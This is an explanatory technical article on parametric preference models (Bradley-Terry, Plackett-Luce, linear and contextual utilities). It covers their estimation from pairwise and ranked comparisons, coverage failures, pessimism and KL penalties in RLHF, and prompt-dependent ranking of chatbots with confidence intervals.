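# Linear and parametric utility models for learning preferences in context, and what happens when they are wrong

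## What does a shared utility model of preferences assume?

Preference learning infers how good things are from the choices people make between them. Most people would struggle to score a paragraph or a robot's reach across a table out of 100, but they can usually say which of two they like better. Chatbot developers collect such judgments to train language models, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Public leaderboards rank language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Economists worked out much of the mathematics decades earlier to study choices such as whether to drive to work or take the bus.

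Many methods in this field make the strong simplifying assumption that one formula, with a fixed set of adjustable weights, can score everything that anyone compares. The same weights have to account for all the choices. If the formula is right, the remaining errors come from having too few comparisons and more data removes them, but if it is wrong, more data can make the result look more certain without reducing the error. To tell which case applies, we first need to know what the formula assumes.

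The *context*, written x, is the situation in which someone chooses, such as a prompt typed into a chatbot. The *candidates*, written y, are the options in that context, such as two responses, two language models, or two robot trajectories. A *feature map* φ(x, y) is a known function that turns a context and a candidate into a list of d numbers, such as an answer's length and how closely it matches the question. The *utility* r(x, y), called the reward in reinforcement learning, is the number a model assigns to a candidate in a context. A *shared utility model* uses one utility function, with one set of weights, for all candidates and all annotators.

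*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how the data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, are collected. Developers draw a prompt from a collection, existing models write several responses, and a labeler ranks them. Nobody observes the utilities, so to explain the rankings, a utility model needs a rule that predicts choices from utilities.

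### From utility to a probability of being chosen

Annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so one comparison does not settle which candidate has the higher utility. The standard way to model this goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people choose by a utility that is partly random. In a context x, the chooser perceives candidate y₁ as worth r(x, y₁) + ε₁ and candidate y₂ as worth r(x, y₂) + ε₂, where the ε terms are noise, and picks the candidate with the larger sum. If Δ is the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), the chooser picks y₁ whenever ε₂ is smaller than ε₁ + Δ.

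How often that happens depends on the distribution of the noise. Suppose both terms are independent draws from the type I extreme value distribution, for which the chance of a draw below e is exp(−exp(−e)). As Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Discrete Choice Models*, describe it, this is a lopsided bell with its peak at zero, a mean of 0.58 and a variance of 1.65. Now hold ε₁ at some value e. The chance that ε₂ falls below e + Δ is exp(−exp(−(e + Δ))). Averaging this over all values of e, weighted by how likely each one is, and substituting t = exp(−e), gives

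P(y₁ beats y₂) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−Δ))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ(Δ), and the equation is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. Equal utilities give each candidate a 50% chance. A lead of one unit gives the better candidate a 73% chance, and a lead of two units gives it 88%. The logistic function is the model's *link function*, which turns a utility difference into a probability.

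A good fit to pairwise data cannot confirm that annotators' judgements contain extreme value noise, because a different noise distribution gives the same formula for pairs. If the extreme value distribution is reflected so that its long tail points towards low values, the difference between two independent draws is still logistic. For choices from larger sets, McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that, among noise terms that are independent and identically distributed, only the extreme value distribution produces the corresponding formula.

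The formula can also be derived without assuming noise. The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) traces it to R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities; the link to extreme value noise came later. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, gives a derivation based on entropy. Among all sets of win probabilities that leave each candidate's average score fixed, the Bradley-Terry ones have the highest entropy, meaning that they assume the least beyond those averages. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth collect such derivations in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The number of derivations helps explain the model's popularity, but it isn't evidence that annotators behave as the model assumes.

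McFadden also noted that the noise can describe either one person whose utility varies from one occasion to the next, or a population of people, each with their own fixed utility, from which the experimenter draws someone at random for each question. The two are formally equivalent when each person answers only once, so a Bradley-Terry fit can treat disagreement between people as if it were indecision within one person.

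### One linear formula, and what it cannot see

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum of features:

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y).

With this utility, the Bradley-Terry formula gives y₁ a probability of winning of σ(θ·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))). The two feature lists affect this probability only through their difference. The consequences are easy to miss when a model gives each candidate its own score.

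Adding the same constant to every candidate's utility within a context changes no choice probability, so the constant cannot be learned from the data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example using a toy problem about when to replace an engine. At low mileage, the true values are 1.0 for keeping the engine and −0.5 for replacing it; at high mileage, they are 0.2 and −0.5. Rawat then recovers rewards from preferences using the convention built into direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The recovered values are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. They preserve the gaps between keeping and replacing, 1.5 and 0.7, but rank keeping an engine at high mileage above keeping one at low mileage, which reverses the true order. Similarly, unless annotators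 compared responses across prompts, any ordering between a reward model's raw scores on responses to two different prompts comes from a convention or from the assumed formula.

The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary, because doubling all the utilities and the noise together leaves every choice the same. The model fixes the size of the noise and measures utility in those units, so a weight of 2 has meaning only relative to how erratic the annotators are.

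The same subtraction removes any feature that belongs to the context alone. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses the question "What is a star?" to show that a scientifically minded reader and a five-year-old want different answers. Suppose the prompt contains that question and mentions that a child is asking. The numbers in this example are invented.

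| Feature | Weight | Simple answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Prompt mentions a child | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Utility** | | **6.3** | **7.1** |

The technical answer has a utility 0.8 higher than the other answer, which gives it a 69% chance of being preferred. The child's presence adds 5 to both answers' utilities, so it doesn't change this probability. A weight of 50 or −5 would also give 69%, so we couldn't determine the weight however many comparisons we collected.

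The mention of a child can change the ranking only if it interacts with features of the candidate answers. Suppose the model has a fourth feature, the product of "prompt mentions a child" and simplicity, with a weight of 3. This feature equals 0.9 for the simple answer and 0.3 for the technical one, so their utilities rise to 9.0 and 8.0, and the simple answer wins 73% of the time. When the prompt doesn't mention a child, the product is zero for both answers, and the technical one wins 69% of the time, as before. One set of weights produces both rankings, but the designer of the feature map must include that product or use features rich enough to contain it.

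Economists meet the same problem when they ask how age affects the choice between cars and buses. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains that an analyst can give age a separate weight for each, but the data determine only the difference between the two weights, so the analyst has to set one to zero.

### Shared weights or weights for each candidate

The travel and chatbot examples use different structures, which are often confused because both are called linear or contextual Bradley-Terry models.

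In the first structure, all candidates share one weight vector and differ only in their features. This is the standard theoretical picture of a language-model reward function. Zhu and colleagues remove the last layer of a pre-trained language model and use the inputs to that layer as the features φ(x, y). Fitting the reward then means choosing one weight for each feature. The reward model used with InstructGPT would have 4,096 of these weights, going by the layer size that Lee and colleagues report. Zhu and colleagues freeze the feature map to make the analysis tractable, but InstructGPT's developers also trained the earlier layers, which changed the feature map. The linear theory is exact only when the feature map stays fixed.

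The same model applies to robot trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, and in Zhu and colleagues' extension to sequences, its features are the sums of the features at each step. Comparing two trajectories therefore means comparing their totals. This adds the assumption that a jerk of the arm counts the same whether it comes early or late, unless the features record the timing.

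The alternative gives every candidate its own weights and applies them to features of the context. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to rank language models. A vector x describes the prompt, each language model i has a weight vector θᵢ, and its utility on that prompt is x·θᵢ. Because the weights differ between models, the context features do not cancel when two models are compared, and one model can lead on anatomy questions and trail on others. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) drops the linear formula and instead trains a language model to take in a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry utility for each model being ranked, which gives a separate leaderboard for each prompt.

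Imbens and Wooldridge show that a model with separate weights for each candidate is a special case of a model with shared weights. With ten language models and 100 prompt features, for example, each candidate can be given a list of 1,000 features, divided into ten blocks of 100. The candidate's own block contains the prompt's features, and the other blocks contain zeros. One shared vector of 1,000 weights then gives the same utilities as ten separate vectors of 100. Only differences in utility between candidates matter, so only 900 of the weights are free.

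With shared weights, a choice between two responses changes the estimated utility of every other response with similar features, including responses that nobody has written yet. With separate weights, a newly released language model has no estimated utility until it has been compared with other models. However, Lu and colleagues point out that a shared weight vector misses anything peculiar to one candidate that its features don't capture. Separate weights are workable for a leaderboard of a few dozen models but useless for responses, because almost all responses are new.

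Other parametric forms change one part of this model and keep the rest. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, which replaces the logistic link with the cumulative normal curve and gives the *probit* model. A neural network can replace the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues use a *bilinear* utility, xᵀΘφ, in which x describes the annotator (age or education, for example), φ describes the prompt and the response, and the matrix Θ holds one weight for every pairing of an annotator feature with a response feature. In the star example, the weight on the product of "child" and "simplicity" would be one entry in such a matrix. With 20 annotator features and 4,096 response features, Θ has 81,920 weights. Lee and colleagues therefore restrict Θ to a low rank, so all the interactions pass through a few hidden factors. At rank two, their formula gives 8,232 weights.

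### What the structure buys

Without features, a Bradley-Terry model needs one number per candidate. This works for chess players, who play many games, but fails for chatbot responses, because each appears in at most a handful of comparisons and new prompts produce new responses. A feature map replaces those numbers with d weights, one per feature, however many candidates there are.

Imbens and Wooldridge give a small example with three restaurants in Berkeley, where utility is −0.2 times the price plus 2 times the quality. Chez Panisse, with a price of 95 and a quality of 10, has a utility of 1; Lalime's (80 and 9) has 2; and the Bongo Burger (5 and 2) has 3. These two weights roughly reproduce the three market shares of 10%, 25% and 65%. They can also be used to predict demand for a restaurant that has not opened. With a price of 50 and a quality of 6, it would have a utility of 2 and a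 27% chance of being chosen over the Bongo Burger if those were the only two options.

Rawat measured how much data different utility models need in a simulation of a worker looking for a job. The worker's true utility combines the logarithm of the wage with a score for amenities such as a short commute, and the models learn from comparisons between 15-period stretches of a career. A model with the correct formula has one unknown weight, and it needed only 25 comparisons for its decisions to reach 99.9% of the best achievable value. A neural network with about 1,200 parameters needed 5,000 comparisons to reach the same level. A model whose formula treated all amenities as equal stayed at 91%, however many comparisons it received.

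The simulation favors the structured model, because Rawat generated the choices from the same formula that the model was given. Outside a simulation, the formula is unknown. The result still fairly illustrates the tradeoff, since a correct assumption saved thousands of comparisons and a wrong one permanently reduced the value by 9%.

### Four assumptions in one formula

Someone who fits σ(θ·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))) to a set of comparisons makes four assumptions, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

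The *noise model* assumes that errors follow the logistic curve, have the same spread for every pair and context, and are independent across comparisons. An annotator who answers carefully in the morning and at random by evening violates this model, even if the utilities are right.

The *functional form* assumption is that utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features, and that those features include everything people care about. It fails for Rawat's worker with the flattened amenities. It also fails when people prefer answers of medium length and the only feature is length, because a weighted sum can then favor longer answers or shorter ones but can't peak at a medium length.

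*One utility for all people* is the easiest assumption to overlook, because the formula has no term for people. Lee and colleagues note that a reward that depends only on the question and the answer assumes a single preference function for everyone. The noise term can absorb some disagreement, as in McFadden's second reading, but only disagreement that looks like independent noise. Real differences in taste follow patterns that independent errors cannot capture. In McFadden's example, a person who definitely prefers a pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to a second bicycle that differs only in color and trim.

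Finally, the formula assumes *no influence from the other options*. The utility of y₁ depends only on y₁ and the context, so the odds between two candidates stay the same whatever other candidates are shown. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Data containing only pairs can't show whether a third option changes those odds. The assumption starts to matter when annotators see three or more candidates at once, or when someone uses weights fitted on pairs to predict a choice from a longer list.

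## How are the weights estimated from pairwise comparisons?

If all four assumptions hold, some list of weights θ* generated the annotators' choices. The standard way to estimate θ* is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Even when the assumptions hold, the fitted weights can be badly wrong, depending on which pairs people compared.

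### Climbing the likelihood

For comparison number i, let zᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The model gives this outcome a probability of σ(θ·zᵢ). The comparisons are independent, so the probability of all n outcomes is the product of these terms. Analysts maximize its logarithm, which is easier to handle:

ℓ(θ) = log σ(θ·z₁) + … + log σ(θ·zₙ).

The gradient of this function, which lists its slope with respect to each weight, is

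∇ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ (1 − σ(θ·zᵢ)) zᵢ.

Each comparison moves the weights towards the winner's features, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the other outcome. A win predicted at 99% barely moves the weights, while a win predicted at 10% moves them a lot. The likelihood is highest when these movements sum to zero across all comparisons.

The curvature of ℓ determines how sharply the data single out that maximum. Statisticians collect it in the *information matrix*:

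I(θ) = Σᵢ σ(θ·zᵢ)(1 − σ(θ·zᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

No term in this sum can be negative in any direction, so ℓ never curves upwards, and −ℓ is convex. Every local maximum of the likelihood is therefore a global maximum, and an algorithm that keeps increasing the likelihood approaches its highest value. This guarantee depends on the utility being linear. With a neural network, the algorithm can end at a lower local maximum. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for nonlinear utilities also contains a term that does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave its removal as an open problem.

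The information matrix also gives the standard errors. In large samples, the estimate θ̂ is approximately normal with mean θ* and covariance matrix I⁻¹. The standard error of one weight is the square root of its diagonal entry in I⁻¹. The standard error of the utility gap between two candidates whose features differ by z is √(zᵀI⁻¹z).

### Three candidates and one weight

Take three candidates with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. Annotators compare each pair 100 times. The candidate with the higher value wins 73 times when 1 meets 0, 73 times when 2 meets 1, and 88 times when 2 meets 0. The gradient simplifies to

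322 − 200σ(θ) − 200σ(2θ).

The candidate with the higher feature value won 146 comparisons where the difference was one unit and 88 where it was two, so the observed total is 146 + 2 × 88 = 322. The other two terms are the total that the model predicts for a given weight. Maximum likelihood picks the weight at which the predicted total equals the observed one.

Newton's method finds this weight by repeatedly dividing the gradient by the information and adding the result to θ. At θ = 0 the gradient is 122 and the information is 150, so the first step moves θ to 0.81. The next two steps move it to 0.98 and 0.995, where it settles. The information at 0.995 is 82, so the standard error is 1/√82, or 0.11, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 1.21. With 400 comparisons per pair instead of 100, the standard error would halve.

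Each comparison of 2 with 0 adds 0.42 to the information, while each comparison of neighbors adds only 0.20. But comparing two candidates six units apart would add just 0.09, because the outcome would be almost certain in advance.

The shared weight also reduces the number of comparisons needed. If each candidate had its own free utility, the estimated utility gap between 0 and 1 would have a standard error of about 0.19. Assuming that utility rises linearly cuts this to 0.11. Reaching 0.11 without that assumption would take about three times as many comparisons.

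If the higher candidate had won all 300 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as θ grew, so no finite estimate would exist. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by capping the length of the weight vector. Others penalize large weights.

Many analysts estimate uncertainty by resampling the data instead of using the information matrix. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, computes its intervals from 1,000 random resamples of the votes, drawn with replacement. Its main model combines the two structures that distinguish most linear models of preference, a separate score for each chatbot and shared weights for differences in presentation.

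### How fast the error shrinks

Standard errors from the information matrix are large-sample approximations. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds at any sample size, and similar ones for rankings of several candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here d is the number of weights, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The matrix Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons, which is the covariance of the feature differences. The norm on the left is the square root of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*), which is the root-mean-square error in the predicted utility gap over the pairs that annotators actually compared. When the feature differences don't cover every direction, the full statement adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ and a corresponding term under the square root.

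The proof bounds the distance between the estimated and true weights using the log-likelihood averaged over comparisons. At the true weights, the gradient of this function is pure noise, with mean zero and size of order √(d/n) in the matching norm. The function curves downwards at a rate of at least γ, so the distance is at most the size of that gradient divided by γ.

The number γ is the smallest value σ(1 − σ) can take given the limits on features and weights. If utility gaps can reach 2, γ is 0.105. If they can reach 6, γ is 0.0025, and the bound becomes about 43 times looser. This is because, as in the example with one weight, a comparison carries little information when one option is almost certain to win.

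For a reward model with 4,096 weights, the bound depends far more on the number of weights than on the confidence level. Requiring 99% confidence adds only 4.6 to the 4,096. Doubling the number of weights requires about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and halving the error requires four times as many.

### Directions that nobody compared

Suppose annotators compare responses that differ in length but are always equally polite. The politeness entry of every zᵢ is zero, so the likelihood is the same whatever weight politeness has. The standard error of that weight is infinite, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change that. The algebra is the same as for a feature of the context alone, but here showing annotators pairs that differ in politeness would fix the problem.

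Comparisons can also fail to separate the effects of several features. If the politer response is always longer, and the difference in length is always proportional to the difference in politeness, the data determine only a weighted sum of the two effects. The fitted model can predict comparisons of this kind well, but the data provide no basis for ranking a long, curt answer against a short, polite one.

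When each candidate has its own utility and there are no other features, the condition can be checked with a graph that has a dot for each candidate and a line between any two that annotators have compared. Zhu and colleagues note that the data determine all the utility gaps if this graph is connected. If ten chatbots are split into two groups of five and compared only within their groups, no number of such comparisons reveals the utility gap between the groups.

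The bound of Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this, because an error in a direction that nobody compared adds nothing to the norm. But a small error in that norm does not guarantee good decisions if they depend on a difference between options that the comparisons barely tested.

### A correct model that picks the wrong candidate

Developers usually fit a reward model to train a *policy*, a rule that selects a response in each context. The *greedy* policy picks the candidate response with the highest fitted utility. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one context and four candidates in which this policy keeps failing, even though the Bradley-Terry model with linear utility is exactly right.

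The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators compare candidates 1 and 2 n − 1 times and candidates 2 and 3 once. The last column of the table gives the approximate fitted utilities for large n if candidate 2 happens to win that single comparison. The fit limits the length of the weight vector to 2, as the proof does.

| Candidate | Features | True utility | Fitted utility after an upset |
|---|---|---|---|
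| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Candidates 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 comparisons between them determine the second weight but give no information about the first. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison between candidates 2 and 3. Candidate 2 has one unit less utility but wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it wins, maximum likelihood raises the first weight to the cap, and the greedy policy picks candidate 1 or 2 instead of candidate 4, which lowers utility by at least 1.0.

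The average loss is therefore about 0.27 when n is large. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker lower bound of 0.1 that holds at every sample size. The error bound still holds because the first weight's error of about 2.4 affects only one of the n comparisons, so it adds about 5.6/n to the squared norm, and this approaches zero as n grows.

The loss comes from poor coverage, not misspecification, since the noise is logistic and the utility is linear in the known features and the same for everyone. It persists because the share of comparisons that are informative about the first weight falls to zero as the dataset grows. If even 1% of the comparisons were between candidates 2 and 3, more data would remove the error. The problem can also be detected from the standard errors. With one comparison between candidates 2 and 3, the first weight's standard error is about 2.3, which is larger than the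 weight itself.

### Pessimism and other repairs

The repair that Zhu and colleagues propose is to score each candidate by the lowest utility that the data leave plausible. They take all the weight vectors within the error bound's radius f of the estimate and use the worst case for each candidate. In a single context, the resulting lower confidence bound is

θ̂·φ(y) − f √(φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y)).

For candidate 4, the square root stays close to 1 while f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the penalty approaches zero. For candidates 1 and 2, the square root grows like √n, which cancels the shrinking of f, so the penalty remains. As long as the true weights lie within the radius, these two candidates can't score above their true utilities of −0.9 and −1.0. Candidate 3 scores zero because its features are all zero. The pessimistic policy therefore picks candidate 3 or 4, losing at most 0.1, and always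 picks candidate 4 once that candidate's penalty is small enough.

In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the features of the *best* policy. The comparisons don't need to cover bad candidates well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Pairwise data determine only utility gaps, so the uncertainty about a candidate's own utility can be infinite even when every gap is well known. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting a reference list of features, such as the most common one in the data, from each candidate's features.

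Collecting better data addresses the cause more directly. The same error bound suggests next asking annotators to compare the pair whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover worst. In the four-candidate case, that means comparing candidates 2 and 3 again.

Reward models in practice are neural networks, for which the exact worst case is hard to compute. But RLHF usually includes a cruder safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is the language model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy π that maximizes fitted utility minus this penalty reweights the reference policy π₀:

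π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(η r̂(x, y)),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. As Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out, if utilities lie between 0 and 1, this formula can't make any response more than exp(η) times as likely as it was before. They prove that the policy built directly on the fitted utility then needs no pessimism, and that order 1/ε comparisons bring its loss below ε.

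This result is consistent with the four-candidate example, because Wu and colleagues measure loss against the best *penalized* policy and their guarantee requires the comparisons to cover what that policy would do. The protection also weakens quickly as the penalty weakens, since the factor exp(η) rises from 2.7 at η = 1 to about 22,000 at η = 10.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proves that the expected loss from greedily picking the top-scored response can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof requires a correct model, comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, and a best response that leads all others by a fixed margin. Because the reference policy does not change as data accumulate, every response it can produce keeps appearing in comparisons, unlike in the four-candidate case.

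The margin condition is strict because it must hold for every utility function that the fit might return. A linear model with freely varying weights violates it whenever each of two responses can rank first under some weights, because changing one set of weights continuously into the other produces a tie for first place at some point. Kang's theorem therefore supports the diagnosis of poor coverage better than it supports trusting a greedy choice between responses with similar utilities.

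### Choosing which language models to compare

The likelihood works the same way when each candidate has its own weights, as in models that rank chatbots for each prompt, because all the weights can be stacked into one long vector. Only differences in utility affect the likelihood, so analysts usually require the weights to sum to zero across chatbots.

Lu and colleagues study an online version, in which prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm chooses which two language models to compare. It has to learn the weights while also picking good models, which it does in two stages. In the first stage, it sometimes compares two randomly chosen models, and the probability of doing so declines over time. Otherwise, it compares the model with the highest estimated utility for the current prompt against a random opponent. In the second stage, it always compares that model against a random opponent.

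In the second stage, the error in each model's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The average *regret*, the shortfall in utility compared with always picking the best model for each prompt, falls like 1/√T over T rounds. The algorithm can stop exploring under the assumption that each language model is the best choice for a reasonable share of prompts, so that ordinary use keeps producing informative comparisons.

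Lu and colleagues tested the method on 100 anatomy questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. They compared answers from LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, using GPT-4 as the judge in place of people. The researchers compressed each question into ten numbers and ran 5,000 rounds, the first 3,000 in the exploring stage. The method did well on both regret and estimation error. A competing method that never stopped exploring estimated the weights more accurately in the long run but had much higher regret.

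The test has two weaknesses. The "true" weights came from fitting the same model to all the comparisons, so the test could not show whether that model was right. And GPT-4o mini beat each rival on more than 95% of the questions, which casts doubt on the assumption that every language model is the best choice reasonably often.

The 95% here is a share of questions, not a confidence level. Lu and colleagues derive confidence intervals for the weights, and in simulations the intervals' coverage approached the nominal 95% as data accumulated. But they don't give intervals for the ranks of the five language models.

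### How wide are the intervals for ranks?

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, construct such intervals. Their model gives each chatbot a baseline utility and its own weights on the prompt's features. For a given prompt, they compute a confidence interval for the utility gap between every two chatbots. They widen the intervals so that, in large samples, there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain their true gaps. Without this correction, comparing ten equally good chatbots with 45 separate 95% intervals would produce about two false differences on average.

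We can turn the gaps into ranks by counting how many models are clearly better or clearly worse than a given one. In a group of ten chatbots, one with two clearly better and five clearly worse than it ranks between 3 and 5. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same step, and certifies that a model is in the top k only if its worst plausible rank is k or better.

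Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to about 140,000 votes from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They chose ten chatbots and described each prompt by ten yes-or-no tags, such as code, math and creativity. For prompts with a single tag, they report a rank interval for each chatbot, using a correction that covers only the nine gaps between that chatbot and the others. The 100 intervals span 6.75 of the ten ranks on average. On problem-solving prompts, eight of the ten chatbots could plausibly be first.

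Only two of the 100 intervals contain a single rank, with Grok-4 first on prompts tagged for specificity and Amazon's Nova Pro last on those tagged for creativity. Both results need some caution, because each interval has a 5% chance of error and these two were picked out of 100.

Some results were sharper for prompts with several tags, including a reversal between Qwen-Max and Grok-4 that a single leaderboard would not show. For a mixture of tags typical of complex coding, Qwen-Max ranked between 1 and 3 and Grok-4 ranked last. For a creative mixture, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ranked between 4 and 10.

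### Prompts far from the data

In a second analysis, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used a dataset of about 55,000 votes, five older chatbots and one feature, prompt length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows 95% intervals that hold for all five ranks together, and the chatbot that the fitted utilities alone would rank first.

| Prompt length | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b | First by fitted utility |
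|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 88 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 | GPT-4-1106 |
| 131 to 240 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 | GPT-4-1106 |
| 470 to 974 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 | Vicuna-7b |
| Over 1,127 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | Vicuna-7b |

Vicuna-7b, a small open model, is clearly last on short prompts. Yet the fitted utilities put it first on every prompt longer than 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to read in full, because its fitted line rises relative to the others and eventually crosses them all. The intervals show that the data don't support ranking it first. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five chatbots could have any rank.

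The intervals widen because the slopes are uncertain. The gap between two chatbots is the difference in their baselines plus the prompt's length times the difference in their slopes. On very long prompts the baselines hardly matter, and both the estimated gap and its standard error grow in proportion to length. Telling two chatbots apart on such prompts therefore amounts to telling their slopes apart, which the method can't do for any pair in these data.

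The calculation assumes that utility changes linearly with prompt length at every length, so the wide intervals do not come from a general caution about unfamiliar prompts. If one chatbot's slope had been clearly steeper than the others, the same method would have ranked it first at 100,000 tokens with high confidence, even if nobody had voted on a prompt that long.

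## What do comparisons of larger subsets add?

People often compare more than two options at once. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses to each prompt, and someone who clicks on a search result picks one page from a list. The information gained from these *subset-wise comparisons* depends more on how many options people rank than on how many they see.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The *Plackett-Luce model* extends Bradley-Terry to a subset S of K candidates by treating a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best of the K candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With linear utility, the probability of picking y from S is

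P(y | x, S) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_{y′∈S} exp(θ·φ(x, y′)).

This is the likelihood for *winner-only* feedback. With *top-m* feedback, people name their first m choices in order, and the likelihood is a product of m such terms:

P(y₁, …, y_m | x, S) = P(y₁ | x, S₁) × P(y₂ | x, S₂) × … × P(y_m | x, S_m).

Here S₁ is the whole subset, and each later Sⱼ leaves out the candidates already picked. A *full ranking* has m = K, and its last term is always 1 because only one candidate remains. When S contains two candidates, dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by exp(θ·φ(x, y₁)) gives σ(θ·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

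Suppose candidates A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. A wins the first choice with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.665. B then beats C with probability 0.731, so the correct full order has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% |
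| B, C, A | 2.9% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% |

Maximum likelihood works much as it does for pairs. Each choice moves the weights towards the winner's features and away from the average features of the candidates on offer, averaged using the model's choice probabilities. The information in a choice is the covariance of the candidates' features under the same probabilities.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

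Every candidate in a subset has the same denominator in the choice formula, so the denominators cancel when we divide one probability by another. For any two subsets S and S′ that both contain y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ | x, S) / P(y₂ | x, S) = P(y₁ | x, S′) / P(y₂ | x, S′).

This equation expresses independence of irrelevant alternatives, the last of the four assumptions. In the example, people pick B 2.7 times as often as C whether A is on the list (24.5% against 9.0%) or not (73.1% against 26.9%).

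The likelihood relies on this property to give each candidate the same utility in every subset, which lets analysts pool choices from different lists. The property also lets it compute the probability of the second choice in a ranking as though the first choice had never been on the list. Both steps can give wrong results if the other options affect how people compare two candidates, as near-duplicates can.

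### Splitting a ranking into pairs

According to Zhu and colleagues, InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model as though each pair were a separate comparison, rather than fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood. This method, called *rank breaking*, turns the ranking A, B, C into A over B, A over C and B over C.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true weights if the Plackett-Luce model is right and the comparisons cover every direction. Rank breaking works because each pair within a full ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model. In the table above, the probabilities of the three orders that put A ahead of B add up to 73.1%, the same as the probability that A wins a direct comparison. The gradient for each pair therefore averages zero at the true weights, and so does the sum of the gradients, even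 though the pairs are not independent.

The dependence does affect the variance. Once a ranking puts A over B and B over C, A over C follows automatically, but rank breaking counts it as fresh evidence. The full likelihood accounts for this overlap, and standard theory says that maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample variance when the model is correct. For rank breaking, Zhu and colleagues derive the variance

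V = H⁻¹JH⁻¹,

where H is the information the pairs would carry if they were independent, and J is the actual covariance of the summed gradient from one ranking. With independent pairs, J would equal H and V would reduce to H⁻¹.

Suppose the utilities of the three candidates above come from one feature with values 2, 1 and 0 and a true weight of 1. Then H is 0.81 and J is 1.03, so V is 1.56, while the full likelihood has a variance of 1.48. Rank breaking therefore needs about 6% more rankings for the same accuracy. If the candidates have equal utilities, it needs 6% more for rankings of four candidates and 14% more for rankings of nine, and the increase never exceeds a third.

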